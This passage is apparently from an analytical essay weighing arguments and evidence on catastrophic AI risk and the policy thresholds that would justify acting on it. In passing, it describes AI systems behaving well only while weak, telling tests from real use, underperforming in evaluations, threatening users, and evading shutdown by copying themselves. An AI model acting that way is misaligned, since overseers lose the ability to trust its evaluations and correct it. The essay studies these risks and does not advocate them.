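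However, we are confident about the chess game because thousands of recorded games show that much stronger players nearly always win, and because we know the champion is trying to beat us. For AI, the second reason is more contested. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by arguing that there will be no simple, predictable relationship between what developers think they are asking for, what they train an AI to do, the preferences that form inside it, and how it acts on those preferences once it has more power. They conclude that the AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

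This conclusion requires more than unpredictability. We can be nearly certain that a lottery ticket will lose because we know that most tickets lose and that the draw favours none of them. If somebody had rigged the draw towards the winning tickets, we could infer little from the number of losing ones. Training is meant to favour acceptable goals in the same way. Bales and colleagues report a similar point by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that people's intentions, the training material and the limits of the technology will all constrain the goals that AI systems develop. So the prediction is easy only for someone who already thinks that training does little to steer an AI towards acceptable goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think this, mainly because of their comparison with evolution.

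### Before and after

Their book also contains an argument about when the evidence would arrive. They describe a gap between AI that is too weak to kill everyone ("before") and AI that could ("after"). Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". If this is right, nobody would survive to discuss the observation that would convince every doubter.

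*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes the book's analogy of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where the ladder ends. The essay objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single fatal threshold, and that the book dwells on accidents in reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the reactors that worked and the crews who came home. However, safe rungs are weak evidence against such a threshold, as are sixty years without an explosion, because people who expect the danger to begin at a much higher level of ability would have expected both.

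Barnett and colleagues, who expect a long intermediate period rather than a sharp line, point out that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong. A commenter under *A non-review* answered that the gap is between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them, and that a method must work on both sides even if the transition is gradual. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with imaginary dragons, which will roast their would-be masters once fully grown, however quickly they grow.

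The commenter is right that somebody will eventually have to rely on a method in conditions where nobody has tested it, but it matters how far those conditions are from the tested ones. An engineer who has worked for years with systems just short of the threshold has less to guess about than one who has only worked with chatbots. In a comment on *The problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader estimated that three years of work with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. That number is only an intuition, but it illustrates how an intelligence explosion would strengthen the argument from the gap, by leaving less time to test systems close to the threshold.

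Even a small increase in ability could be dangerous if an AI behaved well only because it knew it was too weak to get away with anything else. Its behaviour could then change abruptly at the threshold, so gradual progress in its abilities does not rule out this danger. This possibility is the hardest part of the argument to dismiss, but the existence of a threshold does not make it likely, because it also depends on a claim about what the AI wants and understands.

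Some people expect that we would notice and intervene in any case. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't see what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reply as a series of checkpoints, such as deciding whether to automate the whole economy or to give AI access to weapons. They doubt that any checkpoint would help once superintelligence exists, because it could earn its own money, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself before anyone turned it off. But much of their conclusion follows from defining superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain, so it applies less to an AI that is very good at research but mediocre at deception.

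Swoboda and colleagues find more promise in the decision whether to build such a system at all. To use that checkpoint, people would have to recognise that they had reached it and then agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about this, partly because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

### Chalmers's three premises

Yudkowsky and Soares's title is conditional, so someone still has to argue that people, or their machines, will build superintelligence. Chalmers (2010) does this in *The Singularity* with the three-premise argument introduced earlier. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

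Chalmers's first premise is that there will be AI "before long", by which he means within centuries, and each of the next two steps follows within decades. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and expect nothing dramatic in their lifetime. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within 30 years, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and if people can eventually simulate it closely enough, the simulation will be as intelligent in its behavior as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Someone who rejects both arguments would have to believe that human thought involves something no artificial system could reproduce, or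 that evolution had extraordinary luck or help.

The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if we can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because couples cannot improve the process to have cleverer children. A perfect simulation of a brain would similarly be no cleverer than the brain. Machine learning looks much more extendible, since researchers can improve the learning process or run it for longer. The premise would fail if human intelligence were the limit of what is possible, or of what we can build. Chalmers cannot rule this out, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.

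Good's intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. If each system can design a successor that is more intelligent by some fixed proportion, the gains compound. At 10% per generation, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. This requires the proportionality thesis to hold, but only for those 49 generations. If the gains halved with each generation, intelligence would never pass a fixed limit, and Good's argument has the same weakness. Even growth without a limit can be too slow to matter in practice. If the gains were 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on, a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations.

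"Soon after" also requires the generations to be short. Chalmers quotes an early example from Yudkowsky, who later abandoned it, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that an ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the lengths of the generations add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. Even enormous gains do not produce this result if the generations shorten too slowly. A catastrophe would not require infinite ability, which physics presumably forbids, but the rule shows that evidence of large gains is not by itself evidence of a fast explosion.

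A catastrophe also requires growth in the abilities that could cause one. Chalmers separates the ability that drives its own growth, perhaps programming, from the abilities we care about, such as waging war or taking over the world. Those abilities will grow explosively only if they are tied closely enough to the self-improving one. He expects that enough of them are tied that closely, but calls the extent of the connection an open question.

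Chalmers thought the defeater most likely to stop the process was a choice by people, or by the AI systems themselves, not to continue it. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent such research. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he questions whether its intelligence would then grow rapidly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he gives five reasons to doubt Chalmers's third premise and similar claims.

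Thorstad begins with how fast intelligence is claimed to grow. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, it grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months. The same increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations later projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

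Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can respond by making a weaker claim. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that they consider much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme versions "highly improbable" but defends the idea that self-improvement could soon bring changes that matter for safety. This retreat is sensible, but as Thorstad points out, a slower rise by less powerful systems leaves people more time to react, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to do more to show that such systems could cause one.

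Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find because the easier ones are found first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so having AI systems do the research would not remove it.

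But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling in those years, because companies increased their research effort enough to compensate. Harder problems slow progress only if difficulty grows faster than effort, and AI could supply a great deal of effort. Kirk-Giannini compares adding AI researchers to copying a talented engineer called Ava instead of hiring ever less talented people. A reader answered that a company staffed only by copies of Ava would have all her blind spots. Economists can state precisely how growth in effort must compare with growth in difficulty, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines this comparison with bottlenecks in a single condition, but finding out whether AI research meets that condition requires measurements.

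The third objection is that there are bottlenecks. If a process consists of ten equally long steps and we can speed up only nine, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. This is a strong reason to doubt unlimited acceleration, but a much weaker reason to feel safe, since at ten times the normal pace a decade of progress takes a year. The fourth objection, that there are physical limits, is similar. The transistors in the best chips were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they could not keep shrinking for long. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to them. The objection helps Thorstad only if the limits take effect before AI reaches a dangerous level.

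Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study of tasks including chess, Go and weather prediction, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

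Whether chess and Go programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on the scale. Players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed earlier version. Chalmers had warned that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. Thorstad's figures therefore show that the proportionality thesis means little until somebody specifies a measure and establishes that it tracks the power to design AI or to do harm, but they do not refute the thesis.

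Thorstad is most persuasive on Chalmers's evidence for the thesis. Chalmers wrote that small differences in ability between people, such as the difference between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that Turing's advantage as a designer was small, or that it came from intelligence itself, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but designed nothing comparable.

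Like Thorstad, Bales and colleagues want more evidence, but they find the thesis less outlandish than it seems. A more intelligent system might improve its successors indirectly, for example by giving human engineers ideas, and take years of trial and error to do so. This possibility makes the thesis easier to believe, but it weakens the claim that AI++ will come soon after AI+, which is the part that matters most for whether people would have time to respond.

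### A calculation made before the first atomic bomb

Before testing the first atomic bomb, physicists had to work out whether it could end the world. In 1942, while they were planning the bomb, Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen. The first test went ahead in July 1945, and the following year Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

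The fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it, so the calculation compares the two rates. Much of the loss is radiation that electrons give off when nuclei deflect them, which physicists could calculate from well-tested laws. No one had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate near the highest that seemed physically possible. Even at that rate, the air lost energy faster than fusion released it. The physicists still described the experimental foundations as unsatisfactory and recommended more work.

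This case supports the defenders' main claim, because theory gave good grounds for a conclusion about a catastrophe that nobody could safely test. But the theory also needed correct premises. In 1954 the American designers of a new hydrogen bomb were expert physicists working with mostly excellent theory. They wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would add almost nothing to the explosion. Because of that one mistake, the bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons when they had expected about six.

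Biologists have overwhelming evidence that evolution produced the human brain and strong evidence that the brain works by physical processes, so something like the physicists' laws supports Chalmers's first premise. The later steps lack this support. Researchers have not agreed on a unit of intelligence, and nobody has a tested law relating intelligence to the ability to design AI. There is also no law that predicts, from a system's training, what goals it will have once it is more capable than its developers.

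The physicists could also cover a gap in their knowledge by assuming the worst. They chose assumptions that favored the fire, and their calculation still showed it going out. An equally strong argument for an AI catastrophe would have to choose assumptions that favor safety, including steeply diminishing returns and training that mostly works, and still show that disaster follows. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest when they write that an AI's preferences will not match ours however people train it, but they support this with an analogy, whereas the physicists had a calculation. Reassuring arguments also fall short of this standard, because nobody has shown that we would be safe even with the fastest plausible growth and the worst plausible goals.

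### When evidence would come too late

Anyone can protect a claim from demands for evidence by adding that the proof would arrive too late. Suppose someone announces that a hostile civilisation will attack us once there are 100,000 satellites in orbit, and that nobody will see its ships coming. We could not safely wait to find out, and the peaceful years so far would not count against the claim because we have not reached that number. This warning is absurd, but it has the same structure as the example of the ladder in the dark.

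The defender's best answer starts by admitting that a claim gains no support from the fact that evidence for it would come too late. If we would observe the same things whether or not the claim is true, it keeps the probability its premises gave it, which for the satellite story is almost zero. The defender can then use the atomic bomb to show that premises can sometimes be tested in time. If the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from it, but physicists could safely study nuclear reactions and radiation in a laboratory beforehand. The satellite story has no premises that can be studied this way, but the AI argument has several, including whether gains shrink from one round of AI-designed AI to the next and whether the goals instilled by training survive as a system becomes more capable.

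Defenders who give this answer have to let the results count against their theory as well as for it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give more weight to a chatbot's misbehaviour than to its good behaviour, since a bad act that persists despite training is more surprising than a good one that training produced. But they have to give good behaviour some weight. If finding misbehaviour in a test would make their theory more probable, then not finding it must make the theory less probable, and the drop is larger the more likely the test was to find misbehaviour.

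## The view that the standard depends on the decision

Some people think each decision has its own standard of evidence, which depends on how much harm would come from acting wrongly and from waiting wrongly. A mistaken ban would do far more harm than a mistaken reporting rule, so a ban needs better support. This is why the two imagined ministries could reach opposite answers from the same 7%. On this view, sceptics who say the case for catastrophic risk is too weak to act on and defenders who say it is strong enough are both making incomplete claims until somebody names the action.

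### Inductive risk

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because no evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but could accept with much less certainty that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before detonating the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

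One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let officials decide whether it is high enough. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. That reply is debatable, since people can hold a degree of belief without formally accepting anything. But the objection only moves the decision to the officials, who still need a threshold for acting.

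Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better reason to doubt that scientists can hand over a neutral number. Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take this risk long before anyone states a conclusion. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists have since re-examined the same liver slides twice. Among the 50 female rats on the middle dose, the original team counted 20 with tumours. A reviewer for the US Environmental Protection Agency counted 27 in 1980, and a panel working at the paper industry's request counted nine in 1990. The panel's seven experts disagreed so much that they decided by majority vote. After their count, Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin.

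A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, which leads to too little regulation, but calling them all malignant produces false positives and too much regulation. A larger study would reduce both errors, but even a study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Researchers who test AI face a similar choice when they decide whether a model's ambiguous answer counts as deception.

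For Douglas, values can affect how much evidence we demand for a claim, but they cannot serve as evidence for it. The horror of human extinction is a reason to take a small chance of it seriously, but it does not make that chance any larger.

### The evidence dilemma

The best-known statement of the problem for AI is the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped produce. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

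Waiting may not produce the evidence. Tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers know about safety problems they do not disclose, and their internal systems are more capable than any that outsiders can study. A major law usually takes years to draft and implement, while the best systems improve from month to month.

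Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends responding to the dilemma with "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what is uncertain, watch the results and revise. This works better for measures whose effects can be undone. A government can repeal a reporting rule next year, but it cannot recover the years of research lost to a ban or reverse a catastrophe. To choose between measures, it needs a way to compare their drawbacks with what they might prevent.

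### A threshold for each measure

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* and has probability *p* if nobody acts. A measure costs *C* and would remove a fraction *f* of the probability. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *f*)*L*, plus the cost *C*. The measure is worth taking if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

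*p* > *C* / (*fL*)

A measure is worth taking if the probability of the loss exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert. If the loss is 1,000 units and the measure halves the risk, it averts 500. A measure that costs 1 unit is worth taking if the probability is above 0.2%, while one that costs 100 needs a probability above 20%.

With these illustrative numbers, a scenario might justify reporting duties but not a ban. The earlier estimate of 7%, which rested partly on a persuasive scenario, is above the lower threshold but well below the higher one. People who disagree about the risk may also agree about the policy. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% and the median AI expert's estimate of 3% both lie between the thresholds.

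The assumption that a reporting rule would halve the risk is generous. If the rule removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 10%, and an estimate of 7% would no longer be enough to justify it. The better argument for reporting is that it could improve later decisions. The imaginary measurement from the earlier example has roughly a 10% chance of raising the 7% estimate to about 44%, and would otherwise lower it to about 3%. At 44%, a ban would avert an expected loss of about 220 units while causing a loss of 100, for a net gain of 120. A one-in-ten chance of that gain makes the measurement worth about 12 units, even if it prevents nothing by itself.

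This calculation assumes that the result arrives in time and that the government acts on it. It also depends on the initial estimate. The same alarming result would raise an estimate from 0.38% to less than 4%, which still would not justify the ban. For someone who starts at 0.38%, the measurement has no value for this decision, because neither result would change it.

The economist Charles Jones makes a calculation of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. He finds that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of national income each year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he modelled, spending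 at least 1% a year was worthwhile even when he gave no weight to future generations.

Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This helps in judging how much people will pay to avoid a risk of a given size. But nobody can establish the size of the AI risk by counting deaths, as doctors could with Covid.

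### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss were a trillion units instead of 1,000, a ban costing 100 would be justified at a probability of only one in five billion. It seems that anyone could then win a policy argument by describing a large enough disaster.

Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment that first appeared in a blog post by Yudkowsky, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related worry in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which is that some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent as part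 of the loss, and this would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority all the time.

*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, and that most people who work on AI safety think the danger is far more likely than that. This is true, but a particular measure might remove such a tiny fraction of a large risk that its chance of making the difference is tiny too. The post compares such efforts to voting, which we don't usually consider a Pascal's mugging even though a single vote almost never decides an election. The comparison does more to justify action by a government than by an individual, because a government's policies are much more likely to affect the outcome.

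A stronger reply is to count only the loss to people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to concern for future generations, admit that one prominent argument based on that concern goes too far. It implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk, and a democratic government cannot act on that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If a life is valued at $10 million, halving a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone dies is worth half a cent per person, so the mugger would get very little. Halving a 1% chance is worth $50,000 per person, and the dispute in that case is about whether 1% is a reasonable estimate.

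### Measures that backfire

A measure could also make a catastrophe more likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build it or bans on open models. If most applications relied on a few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access that safety work requires. If someone leaked a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

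The formula can account for this possibility. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a ban would halve the risk and a 25% chance that it would increase the risk by half. On average, the ban would reduce the risk by a quarter, so the threshold for a ban costing 100 rises from 20% to 40%. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the average effect would be zero, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the ban.

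This is a serious objection to bans and licences, but it has less force against a duty to report accidents, which does not restrict who can build AI. The objection also applies to some measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. They support open releases and wide access as ways to make society more resilient, but acknowledge that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once people around the world have copied it.

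### Invented inputs

Narayanan and Kapoor extend their complaint about invented probabilities to estimates of each policy's effects, because it can be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. A partial answer is that a decision-maker does not need an exact probability. Someone who cannot say whether the risk is 1% or 10% can still approve a measure that is justified at a risk of only 0.2%.

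However, the threshold depends on guesses about the size of the loss and how well the measure works. The table shows how the threshold changes with the size of the loss if each measure still halves the risk.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Probability needed if the measure costs 1 | Probability needed if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 2% | No probability is high enough |
| 1,000 units | 0.2% | 20% |
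| 10,000 units | 0.02% | 2% |

If the two measures are equally effective, the expensive one always needs 100 times as much expected benefit as the cheap one. That ratio holds even if the estimate of the loss is wrong, but a wrong estimate could undermine a claim that either measure is justified. The calculation also adds together everyone's gains and losses, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that a government must justify a restriction to the people it restricts.

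### Acting before the evidence is in

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do not depend on the disputed probability of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend "no regret" policies, which would help whatever happens with AI. These include early-warning systems, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and a duty to report harmful incidents. If such a policy's other benefits outweigh its drawbacks, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it falls to zero, so people do not have to agree about that risk.

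This test is stricter than the threshold rule. Fire insurance fails it, because a family whose house never burns down would have been better off keeping the premiums, yet buying insurance is often sensible. A cheap measure that halved a 7% risk of catastrophe but had no other benefits would also fail. A set of policies that everyone could accept if the risk were negligible may be far too weak if the risk is high.

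Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again prefer resilience to sweeping restrictions. In passages quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, they say that extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones, and that such interventions also limit people who are not directly responsible for the harm and bypass normal government processes. Someone using the threshold rule would weigh the burden on those people and the damage to normal government against intervening, but would not object to acting on an anticipated harm if it were likely and serious enough.

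People who expect much more from AI sometimes give similar advice. *Radical Optionality*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, starts from a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It proposes building government capacity that would be useful in a broad range of scenarios, because nobody knows which risks and benefits will appear.

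Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, go further and treat a lack of evidence as a reason to regulate. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which can produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 objectives, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. In February 2025, they found that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully met only one, by setting up a government AI institute.

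People who hold this view argue that the evidence we have is not a fair sample. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers, because the documents could later help an opponent in court. If companies can keep bad results to themselves, a shortage of published bad results is weak evidence of safety.

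Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but a self-serving demand for evidence can still be correct. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the mid-1960s, whereas no comparable studies link AI to a catastrophe. Calls for evidence also do not always imply inaction. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors for proposing vague milestones, but Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for "highly committal policy" and also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Their position is close to setting a different threshold for each measure.

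Support for rules that generate evidence is now fairly broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, asks policymakers to set up reporting systems for this purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure requirements and whistleblower protection. They caution that it is too early to know how useful these measures will be.

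A reporting rule produces evidence only if companies report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as one example of the risk of underreporting. If officials are reassured by a lack of reports, a rule with large gaps could make them more confident but no better informed.

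Governments and companies can also agree in advance on what they will do if a particular finding appears. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe measures, such as access restrictions, that the companies plan to adopt as their models become more capable. These "if-then" commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks the finding will never appear gives up little by agreeing, and someone who expects it soon gets a promise of action without first having to persuade the others. But the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what would trigger a response, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such practices work.

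Somebody also has to decide what to do when a test gives no clear answer, as the pathologists did with doubtful slides. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Acting on that uncertainty makes sense when the safeguards impose little burden, but stopping all development on the same grounds would be much harder to defend. A trigger can also fail if a model performs worse in a test than it could, as some models have done in experiments.

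The threshold rule still needs a probability, and the three positions differ on several facts that would help estimate it. These include whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to a catastrophe that has never happened, whether AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress faster than the remaining problems get harder, and whether the goals that training produces would stay acceptable as systems become more capable. The positions also differ on how much warning to expect. If Barnett and colleagues are right to expect a long intermediate period, a government can start with reporting rules and learn from the results, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about a sharp line, the results may come too late to use.

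## Whether detail makes a scenario more credible or less

People often estimate the probability of catastrophe by imagining how one would happen, and a well-told story can seem more likely than it is. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal a model in February 2027. That detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. AI could also take over without the theft, so a takeover that follows the theft is less likely than a takeover of any kind. This is an example of the conjunction rule, which holds that the probability of two things both happening is never higher than the probability of either one.

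### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters follow the rule, and they published the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The more demanding prediction thus received an average estimate over three times as high.

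Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the experiment does not show which group was further from the truth. The first group may have set their estimate too low because they had not thought of Poland. If so, the scenario would have been useful, since learning of a new way for relations to break down is a reason to think a breakdown more likely. But forecasters who learn of one should raise their estimate for a breakdown from any cause, and keep it at least as high as their estimate for the Polish version.

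Tversky and Kahneman thought people made this error because they answered an easier question. People find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded than how likely it is that both would happen. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break 30% of the time, the chance of both is 0.3%, but the 30% comes to mind first and pulls the estimate up.

A motive can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 171 students to rank, by likelihood, what the police might conclude about a secretive importer they were investigating. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. In *AI 2027*, the AI's goals supply the motive, and readers who find the killings believable because of those goals still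 need to ask how likely an AI is to have them.

People make fewer of these errors when they count cases. In another problem, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had a heart attack. Only 25% made the mistake when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed whether such biases are real errors. Kahneman and Tversky argued in reply, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), that judgements of frequency are also open to large biases. Imagining 100 possible futures and counting those that fit a story is therefore helpful but does not guarantee a sound estimate.

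Yudkowsky, whose later book with Soares contains a long story about a fictional AI, gave this warning in *Burdensome Details* (2007). He thought the word "and" should have alarmed the Istanbul forecasters, and he advised readers to ask how anyone could know each detail. One of his examples was a futurist who describes a nanotechnological war that follows China's rejection of an arms agreement. Yudkowsky asked how the futurist knew it would be China. He also warned that people support one claim in a package and then treat that support as applying to the whole package. For example, good reasons for making China the rival in *AI 2027* would do little to support a theft in February.

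One reader answered that people who describe a detailed future usually mean that something like it will happen. *Frankenstein* conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than a general statement would, even though nobody expects its events to happen. The reader admitted that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

### Steps and routes

By the conjunction rule, adding details to a scenario cannot raise its probability. We can calculate how much they lower it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 33%. With ten such steps it is 11%. A reader can therefore find every step likely and still have good reason to think the whole scenario unlikely.

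An outcome can be likely even if every story about it is unlikely. Suppose there are three independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 33% chance. The chance that none happens is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one is about 70%. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that judging by scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Someone who judges a company's safety plan by picturing it working could easily be overconfident.

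Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps misleads when the steps are connected but treated as independent. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strength that will probably help in the later ones. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the product would have been about 14%.

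The steps to an AI catastrophe are probably connected too. An AI that can do the work of the best researchers is more likely than a weaker one to be able to overpower institutions and evade safeguards. But if an AI causes serious harm early on, people may strengthen their safeguards, which would make the last step less likely. Small errors in estimating each step also compound. If someone gives each of five steps an 80% chance, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 17% to 59%.

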